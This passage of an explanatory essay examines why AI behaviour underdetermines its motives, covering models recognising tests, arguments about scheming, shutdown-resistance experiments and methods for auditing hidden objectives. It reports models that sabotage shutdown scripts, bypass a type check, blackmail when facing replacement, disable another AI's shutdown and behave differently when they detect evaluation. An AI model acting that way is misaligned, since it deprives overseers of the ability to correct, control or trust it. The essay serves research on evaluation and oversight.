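Bellot and colleagues found the figures in the second row by random sampling, which tends to miss the extremes. If each treatment's distribution can be off by 0.1, the exact values are −0.6 and −0.9. The figures in the fourth row come from a bound that may be wider than necessary. The last row reflects a general theorem that no record, however long, can rule out any decision if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will work differently.

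An observer can narrow the range of possible decisions by watching the AI in several environments, or by learning more about what causes what. Suppose both the observer and the AI know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whose blood pressure the drug fixes at level A will then recover at the same rates as patients whose blood pressure is at that level without the drug. All of them will recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0, so the AI will choose treatment 1.

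Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Suppose 70 percent of the women in the record recover with a certain treatment, and we want to know what recovery rate the AI thinks the same women would have had if they had been men. The record is consistent with any rate from 0 to 100 percent, so the difference from the actual rate could be anywhere from −70 to +30 percentage points. That range always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never prove that an AI considers its own decisions unfair in this sense.

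### Agents that react to signs of a test

Developers test AI models before release in order to predict how they will behave afterwards. If a model can recognise a test, being tested is itself one of the circumstances that will change. Santos-Grueiro proves a theorem about this case, with three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the agent in a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The candidates include agents that can react to signs of a test.
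3. Two of the candidates behave identically in all the histories that the test covers and differently in some others.

It follows that no test confined to those histories can tell these two candidates apart.

The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, because two agents that behave identically throughout a test will produce results with the same distribution. The proof hardly needs the second assumption. Moore's imitator counts its steps and changes its behaviour after the experiment ends, so it satisfies the third assumption without reacting to any sign of a test. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Its practical importance depends on whether training produces models that satisfy the third assumption, which the theorem cannot establish.

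Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated grid of 10 × 10 squares, on which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always line the bridge across the lava. In deployment, they are there only half of the time. One agent always avoids the lava. The other also tries to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Each ran 100,000 times in each setting:

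| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when there are few guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The dangerous agent failed eight times in testing, one fewer than the other agent. In deployment, it failed in about 97 percent of the layouts without guardrails. Santos-Grueiro designed both agents, so these rates show how large the difference can be but not how often real systems differ like this. The test also could not have distinguished the dangerous agent, which takes shortcuts, from one that uses the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. Both would pass the test and fail afterwards, for different reasons.

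In Santos-Grueiro's demonstration, Llama-3.2-3B printed the label "refuse" when its instructions described a test and "comply" when they described deployment. On new prompts, it printed the right label every time when the instructions were worded as in training. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, it printed the right label only 15.9 percent of the time.

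That figure is easy to misread. Of the 2,880 outputs in the rewording test, 1,920 were malformed and contained neither label:

| Reworded instructions | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a test | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Describe deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Two thirds of the outputs show no policy at all, so the counts do not support Santos-Grueiro's interpretation of the drop from 100 to 15.9 percent, which is that the model selected a different policy in about 84 percent of cases. When the reworded instructions described a test and the model printed a label, the label was always correct. The deployment behaviour almost disappeared, occurring once in 1,440 attempts. The demonstration therefore shows that a model can change its behaviour in response to a fixed phrase, but it provides little evidence that this model could recognise a test from its meaning.

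### How much the context reveals

An agent can treat tests differently only if something it observes differs between tests and deployment. Let R stand for the setting (test or deployment), Z for everything the agent can observe, and I(Z; R) for the mutual information between them in nats. The agent's actions depend on the setting only through Z, so they cannot contain more information about it than Z does. From this, Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behaviour can change, assuming that both settings are equally probable:

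TV(actions in tests, actions in deployment) ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

If the context reveals nothing, the right side is zero and the agent must behave the same way in both settings. If the guardrails are the only difference between the two settings of the lava grid, they carry about 0.216 nats of information, and the limit on the difference in behavior is 0.66. Comparing total variation distances directly gives a tighter limit, because processing a signal cannot increase the distance. The guardrails are present in all tests and half of the deployment layouts, which is a distance of 0.5, so failure rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points. The shortcut-taker's failure rates differed by 48.4 points.

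A low limit is reassuring about average behaviour but does not rule out rare disasters. If an agent can recognise only one deployment situation in a hundred as real, it can still misbehave in that one and behave well in the other 99. The situations that matter most may also be the easiest to recognise, because an evaluator can simulate control of a power grid but will not give the agent control of a real one.

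*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses the same connection to propose training a model so that its internal features no longer reveal whether it is being tested. In some experiments, such as those on flattery and data leaks in one family of models, both this information and the unwanted behaviour declined. The paper describes the method as making test-dependent behaviour harder, and offers no safety guarantee.

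### How well current models recognise tests

When asked, frontier models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The model answered up to five questions about whether each transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

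AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cutoff on the score would classify at least 77 percent of transcripts correctly if test and deployment transcripts were equally common. A model that acted on such a cutoff could make the rate of a behaviour differ between tests and deployment by at least 53 percentage points. The newest models in the study include Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so later models may do better than these figures.

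They may also overstate how well a model can recognise a test in the middle of a task, when it has seen only part of the transcript and has not been asked whether it is in one. The evaluation transcripts contained many short questions and answers, while the real ones were more often coding sessions, so a model could have gained some accuracy by recognising the kind of work. In a separate comparison of real-use transcripts only, the model that produced a transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in scores. All the models rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

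Even the wording of the question can reverse the answer. On transcripts from two benchmarks with realistic tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so almost 90 percent of the time or more when asked about the interaction's origin. A model may well recognise both that a task is the kind of thing people really need done and that someone has put it in a benchmark. The scores do not show which judgement would guide its behaviour.

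Li and colleagues measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. They treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has tested. As evidence of what models do unprompted, they cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluation more often as training progressed, rising from 20 to 80 percent of cases. Such remarks give a lower limit on how often models recognise a test, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

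These measurements show that Santos-Grueiro's second assumption is realistic for current models. They don't establish the third, because a model that recognises every test may still behave the same way during and after testing.

### What training makes likely

If two agents behave identically in every test, the results don't change the odds between them, as with the two delivery robots. The odds then depend on how often training produces each kind of agent. Most of the debate concerns *schemers*, models that behave well in training because doing so serves a hidden goal, such as gaining power later.

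Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, gives the best-known arguments in his report *Scheming AIs*. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, because the goals themselves must lead it to do what training rewards. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well until it is safe to stop. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a weaker, "hazy" version, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

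Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything general. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the examples is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems, yet the trained network answered new problems correctly. Larger networks can represent even more of the bad functions, but usually generalise better.

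Real networks can learn functions that fit their training data and fail on everything else. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks' parameters were close to those of an ordinarily trained network that was right on 98 percent of new cases. Ordinary training is evidently much more likely to produce some functions than others that fit the data equally well.

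They trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The result depends on how we divide the possibilities. The probability of a schemer is 50 percent if we divide them into "schemer" and "not a schemer", but close to 100 percent if we list every goal separately.

It helps to write out what the count leaves out:

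odds of a schemer = (number of scheming goals × average chance of each) / (number of other goals × average chance of each)

If scheming goals outnumber the others by a thousand to one, but training is on average 10,000 times less likely to arrive at any particular one of them, the odds that training produces a scheming goal are 1 to 10. Dividing the goals more finely raises their number but lowers the average chance of each, so the total chance stays the same. A count alone therefore doesn't determine the odds. The average chances are also needed, and nobody has measured them.

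The overfitting example defeats the strict version of Carlsmith's argument, which requires the average chances to be roughly equal, but it weakens the hazy version less. The example shows that training favours functions that continue to perform well on problems similar to the training data. A schemer would also perform well on such problems, as long as it sees no sign that it can safely stop. We therefore can't infer from the evidence that networks learn to add correctly whether they would learn to be honest or to appear honest.

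Carlsmith also discusses the argument that if training favours simple models, it may favour schemers, because a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely models, then calling schemers simple only repeats that they are likely. Simplicity also failed to distinguish an agent's values from their opposite when the planner was unknown. A schemer's goal may have a shorter description, but the schemer needs additional reasoning to work out what its trainers want and when to stop complying. If the simpler goal saved ten bits and the additional reasoning added fifteen, a simplicity prior would make the schemer 32 times less probable, whereas reversing the figures would make it 32 times more probable.

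Belrose and Pope think that what we know about neural networks counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually as the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This argument is relevant but not strong, because large models have learned many sharp distinctions of other kinds. The Llama model also learned to switch its behaviour completely in response to a short phrase, although only because Santos-Grueiro trained it to.

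Their more radical objection is that an AI may have no hidden goal to count. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, both aims would lead to the same meals, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that the frog has no precise inner aim, and that training, like evolution, only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. This answer works for a frog that stays in its pond. But however we describe its aim, someone who moved the frog to a place full of black pebbles would want to know whether it would snap at them. The answer is therefore less comforting for an AI model whose users keep giving it new tasks and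 more authority.

Later writing has shifted from counting goals to asking which motives a given kind of training rewards. *Returning to ARC* says it is quite possible that training will produce models that scheme or seek reward for its own sake, and that no behavioural training setup can penalise these motives. As with record twins, an honest model, a reward-seeker and a schemer that all give the same answer receive the same reward, and the update depends on the reward, not the motive. Which of them training produces then depends on what the network learns more easily. The post gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, but explicitly calls this a guess.

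Some evidence suggests that training can encourage models to attend to the grader. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 finding from Apollo Research that reasoning about the grader emerged in OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning on capabilities alone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also focused heavily on how the scorer worked. Both cases make reward-seeking more plausible than it was when Carlsmith wrote. They are weaker evidence for scheming, because a model can pursue a high score on its current task without having any goal beyond that task.

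### Does underdetermination make alignment impossible?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no such evidence could ever be enough. He reasons that people can put a language model into an unlimited number of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is in effect infinite. Any test covers only a tiny part of those situations. In one of his examples, a model might have learned always to tell people the truth, or to do so only until it gains power over humanity at the start of 2026 and then lie to achieve its goals. Both functions fit all the data from before that date. Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably establish that a model is aligned, and that studying its internal workings cannot help, because this also yields a finite amount of evidence.

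The argument's premise is correct, because the two functions produce identical records for everything before the date. That date has since passed without any model gaining such power, but anyone can substitute a later one, so no observation will ever refute the argument.

An argument of this form would defeat all induction. Everything people have observed about gravity is compatible with a law under which gravity stops tomorrow, yet engineers still build bridges. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with the invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet people still expect the next one to be green. They could not rely on any such prediction if every hypothesis compatible with the data were a serious threat.

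Arvan's argument shows that tests cannot logically prove good behaviour, but not that they fail to make it probable. Showing that would require a reason to give the function with the date a substantial prior probability. The existence of infinitely many such functions is not such a reason, as the example of the network that learned to add shows. Engineers also have sources of evidence other than tests. Nobody can try a processor's division circuit on every pair of 64-bit numbers, because there are more than 10³⁸ pairs, but its designers can prove from the circuit diagram that it divides correctly. No comparable proof exists for a large language model, although its internals may still provide evidence that is missing from its behaviour.

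Unlike gravity or the color of emeralds, an AI model with a hidden goal would have a reason to change its behavior when its overseers lose control. Arvan makes this point when he writes that hiding a misaligned goal is the best strategy for achieving it. But the point supports his conclusion only to the extent that training is likely to produce schemers. Carlsmith disagrees with Belrose and Pope about how likely that is, and evidence about training bears on the question.

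The argument also undermines Arvan's own remedy, which is to deter AI models from bad behaviour through policing and incentives, as societies do with people. Deterrence works only if a model will respond to future penalties roughly as it responded to past ones. Its past responses can't establish that, because infinitely many functions fit them.

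## Finding evidence that separates the candidates

Infinitely many functions fit any model's record, but an investigator usually has to choose between only a few explanations. New evidence can separate them if they predict different results. When both candidates are fully specified, the automaton search described earlier can compute a separating experiment. Explanations of a language model's behaviour are usually looser, such as "it misread the instructions" or "it knew this was forbidden", so the investigator has to design the experiment by hand:

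1. Write down the rival explanations, including dull ones such as a misunderstanding.
2. Find a situation in which they predict different records.
3. Change only what is needed to create that situation, and run the agent many times with and without the change.
4. Check whether the change gave the agent a new reason to act differently.
5. Repeat with the explanations that are left.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind into the language model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library and then commit a file. The library already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors.

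The AI might have been avoiding work, or it might have thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. If it was avoiding work, it should use the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it thought the errors should stay, it should sometimes say so when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. Both results favour the explanation that it was avoiding work.

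The investigators then tested whether the model would hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, and it did not choose the narrower review more often after using a workaround. They concluded that the laziness was real but they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, which they define as knowingly acting against the user's intent. They cautioned that they could easily be wrong, because the model might have recognised the test or failed to understand it.

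The fourth step is easy to neglect. In another case from the same post, Kimi had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. It often copied material from the practice problems into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They took this as a sign of poor judgement rather than deliberate cheating. But a model that was knowingly cheating would also have a reason to stop once it had to report on itself, so the result fits both explanations.

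The post also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a benign explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list shows that such explanations are worth checking but not how often they are right. *Model Incrimination* (2026) provides six more environments for researchers to practise in, and its protocol also starts by generating hypotheses.

### Did models resist shutdown in order to survive?

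A dispute that began in 2025 shows how much can depend on the details of an experiment. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave language models a series of simple math problems. Each model ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer would be shut down. It could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or disable the shutdown script and continue.

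OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. This fell to 7 when Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. With the same instruction, OpenAI's codex-mini disabled the script in 12 runs and its o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction.

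At least four explanations fit the first result. They differ in what they predict for other versions of the test:

| What drives the model | Shutdown interrupts the task | Allowing shutdown has explicit priority | Priority is explicit and the model will be wiped | Shutdown comes after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival matters more to it than instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |
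| Finishing matters more to it than instructions | Resists | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| It cannot tell which instruction comes first | May resist | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| It mildly prefers survival but obeys clear instructions | May resist | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran these versions in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

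| Condition | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown, so the 7 percent figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. In many of those runs, Gemini instead submitted answers early, saved results or read files. In some runs of the second condition, however, it did try to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

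They also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each in the last three conditions, and both always complied. These results count strongly against the first two explanations for the three models in this environment. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent after 1,000 runs with no failures, and about 0.6 percent after 500.

The new prompt in the third condition both set the priority and told the model to keep requesting the next problem, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may therefore come from clearer directions on how to comply.

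The reasoning text suggested another explanation, that the model may have thought the warning was part of a puzzle. In the first condition, Gemini considered this possibility in 33 percent of its non-compliant runs. In the second, it did so in 89 percent of such runs, or about 140 of the 1,000 runs. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence of what drove a choice, but here it gave the investigators an idea they might not have had otherwise.

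Palisade had already tried clearer instructions and got a different result. codex-mini disabled the script in 47 percent of runs even when told to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", compared with 12 percent earlier. This comparison doesn't show the effect of the wording, because Palisade had changed other parts of the setup as well. The largest effect came from moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

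OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users', so moving the instruction to the system prompt should have made the models more obedient. It made them less obedient, and Palisade does not know why. Ambiguity about priorities does not obviously explain the result.

Palisade also found that resistance rose in every model it tested when the prompt warned that the model would never run again. A survival drive would explain this, but the warning also makes the scenario more like fiction, and Palisade thinks the models probably noticed. One reader of the post suspected that the models were behaving as if a hidden grader would score them on the task, as in training, so the reader told the models they would earn points for allowing the shutdown. Under that rule, adding a similar warning made little difference. The reader had tuned the prompt on two of the models, which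 makes the results for those two less reliable.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than the prompts they had written themselves. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, reports the reverse test, which put DeepMind-style prompts into Palisade's environment. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with the new ones. If the rate had still been 15 percent, the chance of seeing no resistance in 100 runs would have been about 1 in 11 million. The prompts, rather than DeepMind's stricter way of counting compliance, therefore explain the difference for this model.

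Reports about a later model, Grok 4, conflict. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter prompts raised its resistance to shutdown from 93 to 97 percent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports 67 percent after one clarification and 2 percent when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Live Science quotes the same words, so its figures probably come from a different test condition, perhaps one that placed the instruction elsewhere. Ambiguity could explain most of Grok 4's resistance if the clearest instruction reduced it to 2 percent, but not if resistance remained at 97 percent.

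By then, the two sides agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Palisade's researchers wrote under their own post that a survival drive was only one hypothesis and mostly not a good explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, but think the environment is too noisy to measure it. The last two explanations in the table predict the same result in every column, so these experiments cannot distinguish them.

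A critic who commented on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that giving an instruction explicit priority makes it a stronger command as well as a less ambiguous one. A model might recognise that staying on would help with its task and still obey, which the critic thought explained the data better than ambiguity does. The DeepMind researchers replied that a model which avoids shutdown only to finish its current task is much less worrying than one that tries to preserve itself whatever it is doing, because a developer can restrain the first with a standing instruction. The critic answered that nearly every task gives a model the same reason to stay on, so it could work this out anew each time.

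Another reader proposed giving the model its goal by training instead of by instruction, and then asking it to shut down. No two instructions would conflict, so confusion about their order could not explain any resistance. The DeepMind researchers expected resistance to be stronger in that case.

Experiments on other kinds of self-preservation have had mixed results. Anthropic reported that models facing replacement sometimes used blackmail, even without an explicit goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Hopman and colleagues later removed a line from such a prompt telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 percent. The line explains most of the blackmail, but not the 18 percent that remained without it.

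By contrast, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI system, with which it had a history of good relations, in 99.7 percent of trials. Dawn Song, whose team ran the experiments, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal, so that kind of language cannot have caused the behavior. The history of good relations may have caused it. Protecting another system is also not direct evidence of a motive for self-preservation.

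*Revisiting the shutdown problem* considers how far such evidence supports fears of catastrophe. The inference goes from some models resisting shutdown in some situations, to future models resisting, to models resisting when the stakes are existential. The paper suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models in Palisade's study could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The last step also depends on why a model resisted, since a model that misunderstands its instructions in a mathematics quiz may have no tendency to resist a clear order in a crisis.

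### Replaying an altered history

Investigators can also change what an agent remembers. Many agents keep a log of earlier attempts and consult it before choosing again. Suppose the log lists strategy A with a score of 0.9, then strategy B with a score of 0.1, and the agent picks A. It may have compared the scores, but it might also prefer the name "A" or pick whatever comes first in the log.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, separate such rules by changing the log in four ways and asking the same agent to choose again. The choices in this table are the strategies that the agent would actually carry out, whatever their current names:

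| Log that the agent receives | Picks the highest score | Prefers the name "A" | Picks the first entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | A |
| Scores swapped between the strategies | B | A | A |
| Entries reordered, each with its own score | A | A | B |
| Names swapped in both the log and the menu | A | B | A |
| Names swapped in the log only | B | A | B |

The three rules produce identical records on the original log. On every altered log, at least one rule produces a different record from the others, and any two of the first three alterations are enough to identify the rule.

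To show that this happens with trained systems, Xu and colleagues built five pairs of programs that turn a log into a stored memory. One program in each pair added up each action's scores. The other, a small neural network, read the entries in order. They trained both to favour the action with the highest total, and checked that the two made the same choices on the original logs and with an empty memory.

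They then reordered the entries, keeping each action with its score. The totals stayed the same, so the right choice did too. The adding programs never changed a decision, but the networks changed between 54 and 80 percent of theirs, showing a dependence on order that the original choices had not revealed. The training logs had grouped the entries in blocks, which may be why the new order changed so many of the networks' decisions.

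Hosted language models may answer the same question differently each time, so Xu and colleagues ask every question twice for each version of the log. They then subtract the disagreement within versions from the disagreement between versions. If answers differ in 30 percent of comparisons between versions and 10 percent of comparisons within each version, the change in the log accounts for 20 percentage points. In their tests of language models, swapping the scores changed decisions but reordering intact entries did not, as expected of an agent that uses past results.

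Replaying altered logs has the same limit as Moore's experiments on machines. Xu and colleagues prove that a fixed table of answers can reproduce any agent's original choices and still give the same answers however the log is changed. A larger table that also contained answers for the altered logs would pass the replay test. The test can rule out simple rules that someone might plausibly have built or trained, but not every imitator.

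A model's history can affect its behaviour in ways that investigators do not expect. *Why did my model do that?* traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier behaviour. The researchers had written that earlier behaviour into its history themselves. No other model they studied did this. They could sometimes find the cause when one simple factor decided the outcome, but found it much harder in more complex settings.

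### Causing failures to reveal a bias

Sometimes a change can separate the candidates only if it affects what an agent experiences. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that watches a person choose repeatedly among several options, each of which works with some fixed probability. The system has to determine whether the person perceives the results accurately, but it can see only the choices and not the results.

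In their model, the person holds a belief about how often each option works. At each step, they draw one random guess per option from that belief and choose the option with the highest guess. Suppose an option really works half the time, and the person notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. They will perceive success with probability

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

An accurate observer of an option that works 75 percent of the time would perceive the same thing. If the same correspondence holds for every option and both people start with the same beliefs, their sequences of choices have the same distribution at every length, so the two people are record twins.

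Biechy and colleagues propose to intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. Their theorem for this method concerns confirmation bias, which makes a person more likely to overlook a failure the more confident they already are. Suppose someone began with no opinion about an option and has perceived 18 successes, so that they expect it to work 95 percent of the time. Let the chance that they register a failure be the square of the chance of failure they expect, which starts at 0.05² = 0.0025. After 30 forced failures:

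| Type of person | Expected success rate before | Expected success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 95% | 38% |
| Biased, with a probability of about 97% | 95% | 98% |

If another option is known to work 70 percent of the time, the unbiased person will usually switch to it and the biased one will almost always stay, so the next choice is strong evidence about which type the person is.

The impossibility result and the remedy apply to different biases. Biechy and colleagues prove that choices alone cannot reveal a fixed bias, such as mistaking half of all failures for successes. They also prove that forced failures reveal confirmation bias in people who are already confident enough. Whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias remains open. Forced failures do not reveal a fixed bias that only makes people overlook successes, because people with and without that bias perceive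 every forced failure correctly.

In the example, forced failures reveal the unbiased person only by giving them a false belief, since they end up expecting an option to work 38 percent of the time when it may work far more often. An investigator who tests the same person again is therefore studying someone the first test has changed. With a language model, the investigator can usually start again from a fresh copy.

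### Investigating the cause of an incident

The Decoder reports that METR, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR also wants them to be able to search the training data and, for the most thorough investigations, remove parts of it and observe the effect.

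The transcripts left open whether the attack depended on the agents' false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts. An investigator could have tested this by telling fresh copies of the models the real scoring rule and putting them back in the same situation. If the copies no longer looked for ways to deceive the scorer, the false belief was probably necessary for the attack. If they still did, something else must also have driven the agents.

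Such a rerun requires a good copy of the original situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends keeping the whole message history and snapshots of the files. Even then, the model may have used outside services that have since changed. Another language model could simulate their replies, but a difference between the two runs might then come from the simulation.

METR suggests searching the training data by having a language model classify the transcripts according to written instructions. The classifier might count how often similar misbehaviour occurred in training, and if it also checked the scores, investigators could find out whether training had rewarded the misbehaviour. Frequent rewards would make it more plausible that the AI learned the behaviour there, but would not prove it, because the same training could also have taught the AI something else that led to the incident.

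Developers can test the causal claim directly by training one version of the model with the suspect data and one without, then comparing them. The result can still mislead, because two training runs on the same data may differ by chance. Suppose the version trained with the data misbehaves in 20 percent of tests and the version trained without it in 12 percent. If identical runs typically vary by 10 points, this difference is weak evidence that the data caused the misbehaviour, and developers need several runs of each kind. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so investigators would probably have to test a smaller model or repeat only a late stage of training.

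METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests using narrower ones to publish the basic facts sooner. Its May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Even an industry willing to allow this kind of access probably couldn't investigate every incident fully.

### Looking inside the model

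Two models that behave identically may still differ in their internal computations. Researchers can test whether investigators are able to use such differences by giving a model a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, even where those systems had known errors. Four teams then tried to identify the objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

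This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the value of internals in particular. The three successful teams also had the training data, and analysing it was one of the methods that worked. Only one team lacked access, and if one of four equally equipped teams had failed by chance, it would have been that team a quarter of the time.

The experiment also had only one suspect. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a harder test with two models that take the same bad action, one on purpose and one by mistake. In the version the researchers tried, both models send money to an address that differs from a friend's by one letter. The guilty model is told to send it there. For the innocent one, the researchers edit the history so that the false address appears everywhere as the friend's. A good method should incriminate the first model and clear the second, because a method that flags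 both has only detected the payment.

Evidence from inside a system can also fit more than one explanation. Suppose a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1, and an investigator finds a unit inside it that is active only when A is 1 and B is 0. The unit could be computing "A and not B", or it could be computing "A or B" minus B. Both give the same value for all four combinations of inputs, so the unit's activity can't show which one it computes.

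Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for explanations of small networks that perform simple logical tasks like this one. They found that different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass tests of whether the network was carrying them out. An investigator who stops at the first explanation that passes such a test therefore has little reason to think it is the only one. Because the networks were tiny, the result does not show how many explanations a large model allows, though a large model has more parts in which to look for them.

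The ambiguity is harmless if the explanations agree about every input and every change to the network, but not if they agree only on the tests run so far.

Even if the mechanisms were clearly distinct, there might still be no practical algorithm that can always tell which one produced a prediction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, examines this problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Its example is an AI system that predicts what sensors will show. The system may predict images of smiling people because the people will be happy, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras.

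ARC's closest example of a hard case comes from number theory. To test whether n is prime, we can pick a number a below n, calculate aⁿ and divide by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most other numbers fail this test for some a, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass it for every a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each prime factor minus one) all divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers pass this test for different reasons, and someone who knew only the test could not tell them apart.

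A better test uses the fact that, for a prime n, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is not prime. Mathematicians had the weaker test for many years before they found an efficient stronger one. ARC worries that training might similarly produce a system that predicts sensor readings well without producing anything that could recognise tampering.

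ARC knows of no clear example in which two distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart. But it considers this weak evidence that such a method always exists, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. The post's author guesses there is a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, certain kinds of model can contain a planted trigger that no efficient test can detect.

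### Evidence that would persuade other people

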